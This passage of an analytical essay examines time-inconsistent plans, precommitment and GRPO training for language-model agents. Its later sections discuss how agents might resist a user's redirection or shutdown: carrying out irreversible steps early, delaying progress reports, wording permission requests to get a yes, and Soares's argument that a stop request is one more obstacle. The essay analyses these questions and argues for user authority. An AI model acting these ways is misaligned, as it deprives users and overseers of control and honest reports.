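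Their disagreement is about how the driver should reason on the road. A learning algorithm that adjusted p slightly after each of many drives would not face this question, because it would respond to the payoffs of complete drives and move towards 2/3. Harder problems of this kind may have several rules that no small adjustment improves, and training could settle on a poor one. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, proved that finding the rule that is best as judged from the start is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast on all large cases.

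### When an agent's context is cut or summarised

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. An agent may produce more text than this on a long task, so developers can drop the oldest text or have the model replace it with a summary. Either way, if two different histories leave the agent with the same text, it will behave the same way after both, apart from chance. For example, if the remaining text includes only the task and a failed test, the agent may be unable to determine whether it has already tried restarting the server, just as the driver does not know whether he has passed an exit.

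Piccione and Rubinstein showed that forgetting a single fact can also break time consistency, even if the planner never faces the same situation twice. Suppose the records in the billing example are equally likely to be in format A or format B, and the agent discovers early on which it is. It can hand over a partial result at once, which scores 0.6 for format A and 0.1 for format B. If it goes on, a summary will omit the format, and the agent will later have to choose a converter without knowing which one is right. The right converter scores 1 and the wrong one 0.

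The best plan at the start is to stop if the format is A, continue if it is B, and always use the B converter. This plan scores 0.8 on average. Once the agent finds format A, it would do better to continue and use the A converter, which would score 1. But it cannot rely on doing so, because after the summary it will not know that the plan has changed, and it will score 0 if it still uses the B converter.

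The agent can avoid this without remembering the format, because a summary that includes the words "use the A converter" would let it score 1 in both cases. Piccione and Rubinstein make the same point about an army officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can send an order to fire. Their driver cannot use memory aids, whereas many agents can write notes to a file.

If an agent has to use its own summaries during training, attempts with good summaries would succeed more often, so training would teach it to write them. If developers add summaries only after training, the agent's training scores never depended on what its summaries leave out. Some forgetting is also deliberate. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) cites protecting sensitive information as one reason to study forgetting, and a company might well want an agent to discard customers' billing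 details between stages of a task.

A summary can also omit an instruction. If it keeps the original prompt but leaves out the user's "do it another way", the agent may return to the old plan. This would look like resistance in the log, although the agent no longer had any record of the request. An experimenter could check by restoring the message and seeing whether the agent then complies.

### Objectives with different discount rates

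Two objectives can each be time-consistent and still cause reversals when an agent combines them. Suppose an agent serves a patient user, whose discount factor is 0.9, and an impatient one, whose discount factor is 0.5. At every step, it gives their valuations equal weight. The agent can take a reward of 0.8 at a certain step or wait one more step for a reward of 1.

Three steps before the smaller reward becomes available, it is worth 0.8 × (0.9³ + 0.5³)/2, or about 0.34, and the larger one is worth (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2, or about 0.36, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward becomes available, it is worth 0.8 and the larger one is worth only (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so the agent takes the smaller one. The agent switches because the impatient user values distant rewards so little that the patient user's ranking prevails at first, but the impatient user's ranking counts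 for more as the rewards get closer.

To keep to its plan, the agent would have to reduce the impatient user's share as time passes. After three steps, that share should have fallen from 50 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the larger reward would then be worth about 0.84, which is enough to justify waiting. The agent therefore has to consider how much time has passed as well as its current situation. The general result is the title of Silviu Pitis's paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on more than the current state and action.

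The same arithmetic applies when the agent has a single discount rate but is unsure what it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) treats discounting as a constant risk that the reward will disappear. If the agent does not know how large the risk is, averaging over the possibilities can produce hyperbolic discounting, a pattern often used to describe human impatience. But each step at which the reward is still there is evidence that the risk is low. An agent that uses this evidence multiplies its weights on all future rewards by the same number, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it keeps to its plan. An agent that went back to its original estimate of the risk at every step could reverse its plan.

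*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) criticises Schultheis and colleagues, among others, for computing optimal policies without realising that the agent would later abandon them. The criticism is right for an agent that always measures delays from the present, but it does not apply to Schultheis and colleagues' formula for the value of a later point, which divides the weights by the probability that the reward has survived so far.

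Ordinary training of language models applies one discount factor to the whole return, so it does not mix rates. Developers could safely combine several rates if they fixed the weight of each date at the start of the episode, since any such fixed schedule is time-consistent. They would risk reversals if they trained a separate estimate of future reward for each objective, with its own discount factor, and had the agent add these estimates in the same proportions at every step.

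## Naive, sophisticated and resolute policies, and when precommitment pays

An agent whose discounting leads to preference reversals may be naive and fail to foresee them, sophisticated and plan around them, or resolute and stick to its first plan regardless. The results differ most clearly under hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, which fits how people answer questions about money. Richard Thaler found in 1981 that people wanted about 30 dollars in three months, 60 dollars in a year or 100 dollars in three years in place of 15 dollars now. Those answers imply an annual discount rate of 277 per cent over three months but only 63 per cent over three years.

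### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership. Buying gives a reward of -1, exercising one step later gives -16, and the benefit of exercising arrives one step after that as a reward of 30. The agent can also go home for a reward of 0, either at the start or after buying.

With k = 1, the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, buying and exercising is therefore worth

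−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising has a weight of 1 and the benefit a weight of 1/2. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so going home is better. Nothing unexpected has happened. At the start, a unit of benefit counted two-thirds as much as a unit of effort, and after the purchase it counts only half as much.

| Policy | What it does | Value at the start | Most it would pay at the start to be bound |
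|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys, then goes home | −1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home at once | 0 | 1 |
| Resolute | Buys, then exercises | 1 | 0 |

Let Vₙ(π, h) be the average reward still to come after history h if policy π chooses the actions and a reward j steps later is weighted as if it were delayed by n + j steps. A policy π is resolute if no other policy has a higher Vₙ at any history h that is n steps long, which means that it keeps using the weights it had at the start. A naive policy resets n to 0 at every history, finds a plan that maximises V₀ and takes only that plan's first action before planning again, so it may never finish any of its plans. A sophisticated policy also resets n to 0 at every history, but it values each action by assuming that the same policy will choose all later actions.

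The three definitions coincide under exponential discounting. Under other discount weights, a resolute policy may need to know how much time has passed. Suppose the agent gets a free gym membership at the start. Exercising at once is worth −1, so the resolute agent goes home. If it reaches the same gym one step later, exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 under its starting weights, so it stays and exercises.

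### The price of a binding device

The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 for a device that forces it to exercise, because the device raises its value from 0 to 1. The naive agent would gain more, going from −1 to 1, but would pay nothing because it already expects to exercise.

An agent can also bind itself without paying anything. If it agrees at the start to forfeit 2 for going home after buying, going home becomes worse than exercising, so it exercises and never pays the forfeit. But after buying, it would pay up to 1 to be released from the agreement. As with Schelling's house buyer, the agreement works only if the other party will not sell the release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a workplace savings scheme that addresses this problem by requiring a month's notice to leave, so an employee cannot leave the scheme to pay for something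 tempting today.

A device that allows no exceptions can be worth less than nothing. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the agent hurts its knee after buying, which raises the cost of exercising from 16 to 60. An agent that must exercise even then has a starting value of

−1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−60/2 + 30/3) = −1.2

and would do better to stay at home. If the device released it after an injury, its value would be −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Precommitment therefore pays when the agent would otherwise reverse its plan, the device costs less than the reversal does, and the device leaves room for news.

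### Later selves as players in a game

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player who chooses one action and judges the outcome by the weights that step gives to rewards. In their example, the first player gives rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. This player can take a reward of 4 immediately, worth 8 under these weights, or take a reward of 1 and let the second player choose. The second player can take 3 at step 2, or 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3.

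The first player values the sequence 1, 3 at 5 and the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 9, so it prefers the longer one. But the second player gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1, so it values the single reward of 3 at 9 and the pair 1, 3 at 6, and would choose the single reward. The first player foresees this and takes the 4. A naive agent would continue, expecting 9, and get 5.

A sophisticated policy in this sense is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player at any history could do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one exists in their setting, but there may be several, with different values. One example is the agent described earlier, which can collect a slowly growing reward and looks only two steps ahead. Each player collects if it expects the next one to wait, and waits if it expects the next one to collect. In one equilibrium, therefore,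 the players at odd-numbered steps would collect, and the agent gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the players at even-numbered steps would collect, and the agent gets 2/3 at step 2. Foresight alone does not determine which equilibrium the agent will follow, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as a further reason to use time-consistent weights.

### Whether resolve is rational

Philosophers disagree about whether a free agent should ever carry out a plan it no longer prefers. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives an example in which resolve looks attractive. At the start of a coffee break, a viewer wants to watch one episode of a series and then work. After one episode, the viewer will prefer to watch another, and after two, will wish they had stopped at one. A sophisticated viewer foresees this and watches nothing, despite preferring one episode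 to none before, during and after the temptation.

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) objected that the standard theory of rational choice makes people settle for a second-best outcome. In the argument Thoma examines, McClennen defended resolute choice where it leaves the agent better off than sophisticated choice at some times and worse off at none. Watching exactly one episode meets this condition.

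David Gauthier reached a similar view by assessing whole ways of deliberating rather than single choices. The standard test is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you do not have to drink it to keep the money. But someone who always does what is best at the time will have no reason to drink it, knows this in advance, and so cannot form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to drink, because people whose way of deliberating lets them carry out such plans end up richer. Many philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

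Michael Bratman takes a position between resolve and sophistication. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that people have good reason not to keep reopening their plans, because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman finds pure resolve too rigid, but thinks pure sophistication cannot explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan when they now rank another option higher. Bratman proposes asking whether one would look back at the plan's end and regret having abandoned it. This test supports stopping after one episode, but it gives no reason to drink the toxin.

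Defenders of sophisticated choice reply that an agent's preferences at the time of choice should already include everything it cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* argues that if the agent values keeping its word, that belongs in the description of the outcomes. It is then unclear what choosing against its preferences would mean. The economist Peter Hammond treats each decision as the start of a new problem. In his *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), the agent's choice at a decision point does not depend on what it once planned to do there. He argued earlier that only an agent that maximises expected utility can always count on following the plan it judges best at the start. On this view, the way to fix self-defeating plans is to improve the agent's preferences rather than to make it resolute.

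Thoma objects to both defences of resolve. Which way of deliberating is best depends on the standard used, and if the standard is the agent's current preferences, the best way changes when they do. In the middle of the break, it is one that allows a second episode. McClennen's argument treats the earlier and later selves as partners in a bargain, but if they are separate, the later one never agreed to it, and if they are the same person, that person has changed her mind. Thoma compares this with two farmers who agree to help each other with the harvest. If the farmer who is owed help decides he would rather work alone, the other has no reason to force help on him.

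This objection is strong when the agent's aims really change. Thoma also allows that a tempted person may be confused about what she wants while her deeper aims stay the same. Resisting temptation is then the best way to achieve those aims, and it needs no special theory of resolve.

Resolve is harder to defend in the gym example than in the coffee break. After buying the membership, the agent would rather never have bought it than exercise. Exercising therefore makes the agent worse off by its preferences at that point, which fails McClennen's condition. It also fails Gauthier's, which releases an agent from a resolution if keeping it would be worse than never having made it. Bratman's condition may still support exercising, since the agent will be glad of the benefit by the end. Being "resolute" in Skalse and Abate's sense therefore demands more than some philosophers who defend resolve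 would require.

### Which policy training rewards

A trained policy resembles Thoma's person with unchanging aims, because the developers' scoring rule stays the same even if the agent's ranking of the next step changes. Suppose the developers scored whole gym episodes using hyperbolic weights applied from the start of each episode. Buying and then exercising would score 1, going home at once 0, and buying and then going home −1. Training would make the agent more likely to exercise after buying, because those episodes score higher than the ones where it buys and goes home. The resolute policy would score highest, even though the same weights, reapplied after the purchase, would favour going home.

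Training might not reach the policy of buying and then exercising. If the agent exercises after fewer than half of its purchases, buying scores less on average than going home. Before the agent has learned to exercise, training could therefore teach it not to buy.

An algorithm that learns values step by step can produce a different policy. Suppose it restarts the discounting at each state and averages the returns that follow each action. After buying, exercising averages −1 and going home averages 0, so the agent learns to go home. Since the agent now goes home after buying, buying averages −1, and the agent learns not to buy. It ends up with the sophisticated policy without reasoning about its future self.

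Many value-learning algorithms don't wait for the full return, but estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. This works with exponential discounting because the relative weights of the remaining rewards stay the same as time passes. In the gym example, exercising is worth −1 to an agent that has just bought a membership, but it contributes −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the value of the plan at the start, and no discount factor can turn −1 into 2. Skalse and Abate point out that naive and sophisticated values generally have no step-by-step equation of the usual kind, and that resolute values have to depend on elapsed time.

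If developers used the shortcut anyway and halved the next state's value at every step, they would get an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5. To this agent, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 at the start. It stays at home like the sophisticated agent, but a binding device would be worth nothing to it, because it never prefers exercising to staying at home.

Language-model agents usually train without discounting, so for them the more relevant kind of reversal comes from the user.

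### A redirection as a reversal from outside

At the start of the billing migration, the user wants the records moved in a certain way. By saying "do it another way", the user ranks that plan below another, much as the gym-goer, after the purchase, ranks exercising below going home. In this respect, a redirection is a reversal imposed on the agent's plan from outside. If the developers still score the episode by the original goal, their score corresponds to what Ulysses wanted before he sailed, and the user's message corresponds to the Sirens' song.

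A resolute policy would read the message and carry on with the old plan. It would need to block the message only if the user could also stop it by force. A policy that obeys every message it receives would lose its score on the old goal each time, so it could gain by acting beforehand, for example by carrying out the irreversible steps early or delaying a progress report that would lead the user to object. Such precautions do not always raise the return, but a record of obeying messages is still weak evidence that an agent does nothing to prevent them.

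The comparison with Ulysses leaves out the information that a message can carry. The Sirens' song changes what he wants without telling him anything useful about the route, whereas a user may have written "do it another way" after finding that the new database breaks the company's tax reports. In Hammond's reading of the story, earlier sailors died because they saw only a short route and a long one, and the sorceress Kirke told Ulysses about the danger, the wax and the ropes. A redirection can be more like her warning than the song, because it can add an option that the original plan left out. An agent that has made itself unreachable can't learn of that option and has to continue with its plan, like the gym-goer who has to exercise on an injured knee.

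The user also has authority over the task. Ulysses could reasonably put his earlier wishes above his later ones, but an agent has no such right to put the user's first instruction above the second, since both come from the same person. An agent that finishes a migration its user no longer wants is like the farmer who insists on helping. Even when people bind themselves, their later wish sometimes deserves priority. Thoma cites a woman who resolves not to have an epidural and then asks for one during labour.

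A user can tell an agent in advance to refuse a later order, as Ulysses told his crew. For example, the user might write at the start, "If I get impatient tonight and tell you to skip the backups, refuse." An agent that then refuses is following its user's instructions. But if the user later says that the backup disk is failing and corrupting the files, the original order didn't account for that, and the agent should at least ask before holding to it.

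## How an end-of-episode reward acts on abandoning and revising a plan

When developers score only the finished migration, the decision to give up on the fast tool gets no score of its own. The training algorithm has to infer whether it was a good decision from how whole attempts ended. Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) for this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents.

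### One update from eight attempts

Suppose the agent attempts the billing migration eight times. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.433. The result, called the attempt's advantage, is about +1.73 for each success and about −0.58 for each failure.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage equally to every token the agent wrote in that attempt, pushing the tokens' probabilities up for the two successes and down for the six failures. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this equal treatment from three choices: a single reward at the end, no discounting and one average for the whole group.

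Suppose the agent abandoned the fast tool in three of the eight attempts, and one of those three succeeded. The total push on abandoning it is 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +0.58. The agent kept the tool in the other five attempts, one of which also succeeded, so the total push on keeping it is about −0.58. The update makes abandoning the tool more likely.

If the one successful switch had failed, the group would have had a single success, with an advantage of +2.65, and seven failures, each at −0.38. The push on abandoning the tool would then have been about −1.13. Because one different outcome can reverse the direction of the push, only the average over many groups is reliable.

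If all eight attempts in a group succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n has mixed results with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Explore More, Drift Less* that when the agent solves a task 5 per cent of the time, the probability of mixed results is 34 per cent with groups of eight and 81 per cent with groups of 32.

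### Dropping a plan that was working

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of dropping a working plan for no reason, and that dropping it ruins the attempt. The agent then finishes a task of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Attempts that finish | Attempts needed per success | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 97% |
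| 500 | 0.7% | 152 | 5% |

Occasional needless switching does little harm on short tasks but makes most attempts at long ones fail. Cutting the rate of needless switches from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent raises the success rate by about 1 percentage point on the 10-step task and by 4 points on the 100-step task. On the 500-step task it adds only 0.4 points, because almost every attempt still fails. Training therefore discourages needless switching most strongly on tasks that are long for the agent but that it can still sometimes complete. As the agent makes fewer needless switches, it begins to complete longer tasks, and training on those tasks continues to discourage the habit.

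*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to errors in general, and notes that it assumes a constant error rate and no self-correction. In the paper's experiments, the error rate was not constant. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those that answered without reasoning fell below 50 per cent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers, models made more mistakes later, except for those that reasoned before answering.

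It is harder to tell how failure rates change within realistic tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. He later withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the rate falls. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves behind both claims cannot show which is right. If half of all tasks have a failure rate of 1 per cent per step and half have 5 per cent, the average rate starts at 3 per cent. After 50 steps, most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, so the average among the survivors is about 1.4 per cent, even though the failure rate for each task has not changed.

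Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. The constant 1 per cent is therefore only an illustration, and these studies count mistakes of all kinds, not abandoned plans. (Goal drift, in which an agent's aims shift over a long task, needs measurements of its own.)

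### Dropping a plan that was failing

The same reward also favours abandoning a plan that has failed. Suppose a plan works 60 per cent of the time, a check halfway through reveals whether it has failed, and a replacement works half the time. An agent that never switches succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts. An agent that switches whenever the check shows a failure succeeds in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent. An agent that switches regardless of the check succeeds in 50 per cent.

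The benefit depends on how accurate the check is. If it flags 80 per cent of failing plans but also 20 per cent of working ones, switching on every flag succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it instead flags 60 per cent of working plans and the same share of failing plans as before, switching on every flag succeeds only 58 per cent of the time, and the agent would do better to ignore the check. An agent that learned in an environment where false alarms were common might then look stubborn in one where warnings are accurate.

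Training on results therefore favours changing plans when there is good reason to and discourages it otherwise. Some evidence suggests that skill at long tasks includes both abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs of GPT-4 with runs of a later model and found that the later model adapted to mistakes much better, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This correlation does not show that adaptability causes success on SWE-bench, since generally better models would probably do well on both.

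### Crediting the right decision

GRPO can penalise a switch even when switching is the better choice, because it compares the attempt with a group average that includes attempts in which nothing went wrong. In the last example, suppose the agent switches after only half of the failed checks, so its overall success rate is 70 per cent. When it switches after bad news, it succeeds half the time, and its reward averages 0.20 below the group average. When it carries on after bad news, it always fails, and its reward is 0.70 below. The update pushes down the probability of both responses, but it pushes carrying on down more, so switching still becomes more likely relative to carrying on.

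Mishra and colleagues call this mismatch a bias that grows over the course of an episode. It distorts the credit given to each decision, but by the same amount for every option at that point, so the average update still favours the better option. Individual updates are noisier, however. In a small group, the agent may have sampled only the switch, so an unlucky result makes switching less likely even though there is no result from keeping the plan to compare it with.

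The noise gets worse as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this problem, reports that agents' training episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that after one wrong tool call on turn 3, dozens of correct actions get the same penalty as the mistake. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that outcome-based methods can need exponentially more attempts as tasks lengthen, as in the table above. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the difficulty as variance that can grow exponentially with task length. But the variance of a pass-or-fail score can't exceed 1/4, so with such scores the main problem is that the signal shrinks.

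In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on simulated household tasks. A small model trained with GRPO succeeded on 77 per cent of short tasks and 54 per cent of long ones. "Long" meant that the shortest solution took more than seven steps, which is very short by the standards of current agents. At the peak, more than 40 per cent of the actions that recurred in identical situations received a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another. Some of this inconsistency is unavoidable, because even a good decision may succeed only half the time.

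The original version of GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution to the training update by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a source of bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that tokens in long attempts get less reinforcement after a success, and less punishment after a failure, than tokens in short attempts. An attempt that goes wrong and recovers is usually longer than one that goes smoothly, so a success that involved a change of plan usually gets less reinforcement per token.

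Suppose the group average is 0.4 and the agent must choose between a quick patch and a rework. The patch succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The rework succeeds 65 per cent of the time but triples the attempt's length. Relative to the average, the patch scores +0.10 and the rework +0.25. Dividing by length leaves 0.10 for the patch and 0.083 for the rework, so the update favours the patch even though it succeeds less often. On an easy task with a group average of 0.8, both options score below average, and dividing by length shrinks the penalty for the longer attempt. The update would then favour the rework even if it succeeded only 30 per cent of the time. Pu and colleagues avoid this by giving every token the agent wrote equal weight, whatever the length of the attempt.

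### Rewards for single steps

Several methods are meant to score individual decisions more directly. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) describes GiGPO as keeping GRPO's score for the whole attempt and adding a comparison between actions the agent took from the same state. In the example of the failed check, the average result from that point is 0.25, so switching would score +0.25 and carrying on −0.25. This is the right comparison, but it requires several attempts to reach the same state. Wang and colleagues point out that this happens less often as long attempts diverge from one another. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats these comparisons as noisy, and its method varies the mix of whole-attempt and single-step credit by decision.

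Other methods score individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version in which a second model scores each step of reasoning, and each token receives credit for the scores of its own step and the later ones. *DRACO* (2026) gives each step of an attempt its own advantage instead of one shared by all the steps. *ProCAP* (2026) adds credit for each turn to GRPO's usual advantage, so the model can still learn from a group of attempts that all end the same way. Wang and colleagues reward milestones, such as picking up or heating an object, and give more credit to actions shortly before one. Their method succeeded on 93 per cent of the long household tasks, compared with 80 per cent for GiGPO.

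Rewards for steps can also change which plan earns the most reward. Suppose developers give 0.2 for each of three remaining stages of the original migration plan and 1 for passing the final tests. A check then shows that the plan will fail. An agent that carries on can still collect 0.6 for the stages. Switching plans earns no stage rewards and gives it a 50 per cent chance of passing the tests, for an expected reward of 0.5. Training would therefore teach the agent to complete a plan that it has already found will fail. The agent is time-consistent, because the rewards never change during the episode. Milestones that every successful plan must include are less likely to cause this problem than milestones taken from one plan.

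Pu and colleagues make a similar objection to partial credit, and argue that developers often use it because they sample too few attempts. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on everyday digital tasks that take dozens of turns, rewarding only complete success. They used large groups of attempts, kept the hardest tasks and trained only on fresh attempts. In February 2026 the model reached the top of the public leaderboard for AppWorld, the benchmark they used, with 87 per cent on its normal test set. Outcome-based reward therefore worked at that length despite noisy credit. But larger groups help less when success is very rare. At the 0.7 per cent success rate of the 500-step example, even a group of 32 would include both successes and failures only 19 per cent of the time.

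### Histories that no attempt reaches

Each term in the GRPO update corresponds to a token that the agent actually wrote in one of its attempts. Suppose 40 per cent of attempts reach a failed check, and the agent responds by switching plans only 1 per cent of the time. A group of eight attempts then contains a switch only about 3 per cent of the time, and the other groups provide no evidence that switching is better. An agent that rarely switches at the start of training may therefore keep doing so for a long time, even though switching earns more reward.

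The update also does not act directly on the agent's reply to a stop message if no such message came up in training, but it can still change that reply, because the same parameters produce all of the agent's behaviour. Training the agent to persist after error messages might also make it persist after people object, or might leave its earlier training in following instructions intact. Many versions of GRPO add a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier copy of itself, but this penalty compares the two models only on text from the sampled attempts, so it does not rule out either outcome.

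### Whether a stop request is one more obstacle

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that this silence should not reassure anyone. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that no plan foresees.
2. To succeed at them reliably, a system has to find ways around new obstacles and return to the same target each time.
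3. A system that does this "wants" the target in a behavioural sense, whatever is going on inside it.
4. The target need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for.
5. An attempt to shut the system down is an obstacle to its target, so a system that is good at removing obstacles will tend to remove this one too.

The arithmetic of switching supports the first two steps of Soares's argument. An agent that drops a broken tool and finds another way to pass the tests is reorienting towards a target, and outcome-based reward favours it over an agent that gives up or repeats the same command. The third step is a definition. For the fourth, Soares compares training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who want good meals and warm nights and who invented birth control. Soares admits giving even less argument for this step than for the others.

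The argument depends mostly on its last step, that what the agent learns from tool failures carries over to messages from the user. A corrupted date and a stop request both prevent the agent from passing the original tests, but only the corrupted date is evidence about how to pass them. Training on tool failures teaches the agent to find another way to get the result. To apply this to the user, the agent would have to treat the user's message as an obstacle to the result rather than a change in which result to pursue. An agent that aims for whatever the user currently wants would not do that.

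Developers could also train an agent to ask permission before any large action. The agent would probably keep asking, but asking may not be enough if the rest of its training rewards a particular result. It could word its questions so that the user says yes, or prefer plans whose steps are each too small to need permission. Asking permission is a good safeguard only if misleading the user does not raise the agent's score.

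A critical review posted under Soares's essay describes three other ways to avoid the problem. An agent could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Developers could build its drive to finish so that it does not extend to deceiving or overpowering people. Or they could keep people in the loop and not build agents that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer thinks all three are possible in principle but expects difficulties with each.

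### Whether habits are enough

Another reply is that an agent might complete long tasks without any general ability to remove obstacles. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two researchers, one suggests that an AI could carry out a six-month machine-learning project by combining habits it has learned, such as breaking a problem into parts and testing ideas. The AI might know how to break into a server to take more computing power but never consider doing so, because it had not learned to use that strategy for research.

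The other researcher replied that research constantly requires people to notice what they lack and get it, so an AI that had practised this in thousands of settings would probably use what it already knows about servers. The same researcher added that any truly new six-month project would include at least ten parts that are further from the training data than stealing computing power is. The first researcher could not refute this, but still doubted that people can judge by intuition what is "further from the training data".

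GRPO gives every step of an attempt equal credit, which lends some support to the habits view. Mishra and colleagues suggest that reinforcing whole attempts encourages a model to repeat successful patterns whole rather than recombine their parts. They offer this as a possible explanation, and their experiments used a small model on school mathematics. The habits view also weakens as agents improve, because longer and more varied projects leave less room for fixed habits. Even if the view is right, agents could still resist being stopped. For example, an agent could learn a habit of delaying its progress reports if attempts with late reports happened to succeed more often.

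### Coherence as a pressure

Soares's argument is related to an older one about coherence. An agent is coherent, roughly, if its choices are consistent with pursuing one set of preferences. People have argued that advanced AI will tend to become coherent and pursue goals, because incoherent agents waste resources. Rohin Shah objected that no predictions follow from this, because any behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground may have the goal of making exactly those twitches.

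Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. In one example, an assistant buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to 7 dollars to add morning classes, and then accepts a 1-dollar discount for coming only in the evening. It now pays 6 dollars and can't use the classes. If the assistant has preferences about money and gym access, these choices serve them badly, so it or its makers have a reason to change it, even though someone could invent a goal that the sequence serves perfectly.

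Grace names three ways this pressure could act: agents may correct themselves, the process that produces them may select for coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete others. Outcome-based training is an example of the second. It makes needless switches less likely because they reduce the agent's chance of success, even if the agent never notices its own incoherence. Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals, since nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Outcome-based training discourages only the inconsistencies that lower the agent's score on the tasks it attempts.

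John Wentworth defines coherence more exactly in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, using Bellman's backward calculation. In the example, a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99 with any of four operations, and only the final number earns points. The player keeps a table of what each number is worth at each turn. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The table is coherent at that point if the value of 23 equals the highest value among those four numbers one turn later. If every entry passes this test and the final values are right, choosing the highest-valued option each turn gives the best possible result.

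The points appear only in the last column of the table, so the test is the same whatever the player's goal. Wentworth stresses that the test rules out any table only when the goal concerns something distant. If rewards can depend on each step, some set of rewards will fit any table of values. Outcome-based reward depends only on the final result, so coherence constrains an agent most in that case. However, the example leaves out chance and approximation, and a model trained with GRPO keeps no table of values. For such systems, Wentworth asks whether any coherent set of values would fit their choices. An agent that always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie fails this test unless it is indifferent between the three.

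A commenter objected that the essay seems to allow only for an agent that coherently pursues a distant goal or something as inert as a rock. A person can want to get out of debt and also to behave honourably along the way, just as an agent can want to finish the migration and also to leave its user in control. Since the coherence test does not depend on the goal, pressure towards coherence does not favour an agent that sticks to its first instruction over one that follows the latest.

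### Whether goals stop at the end of the episode

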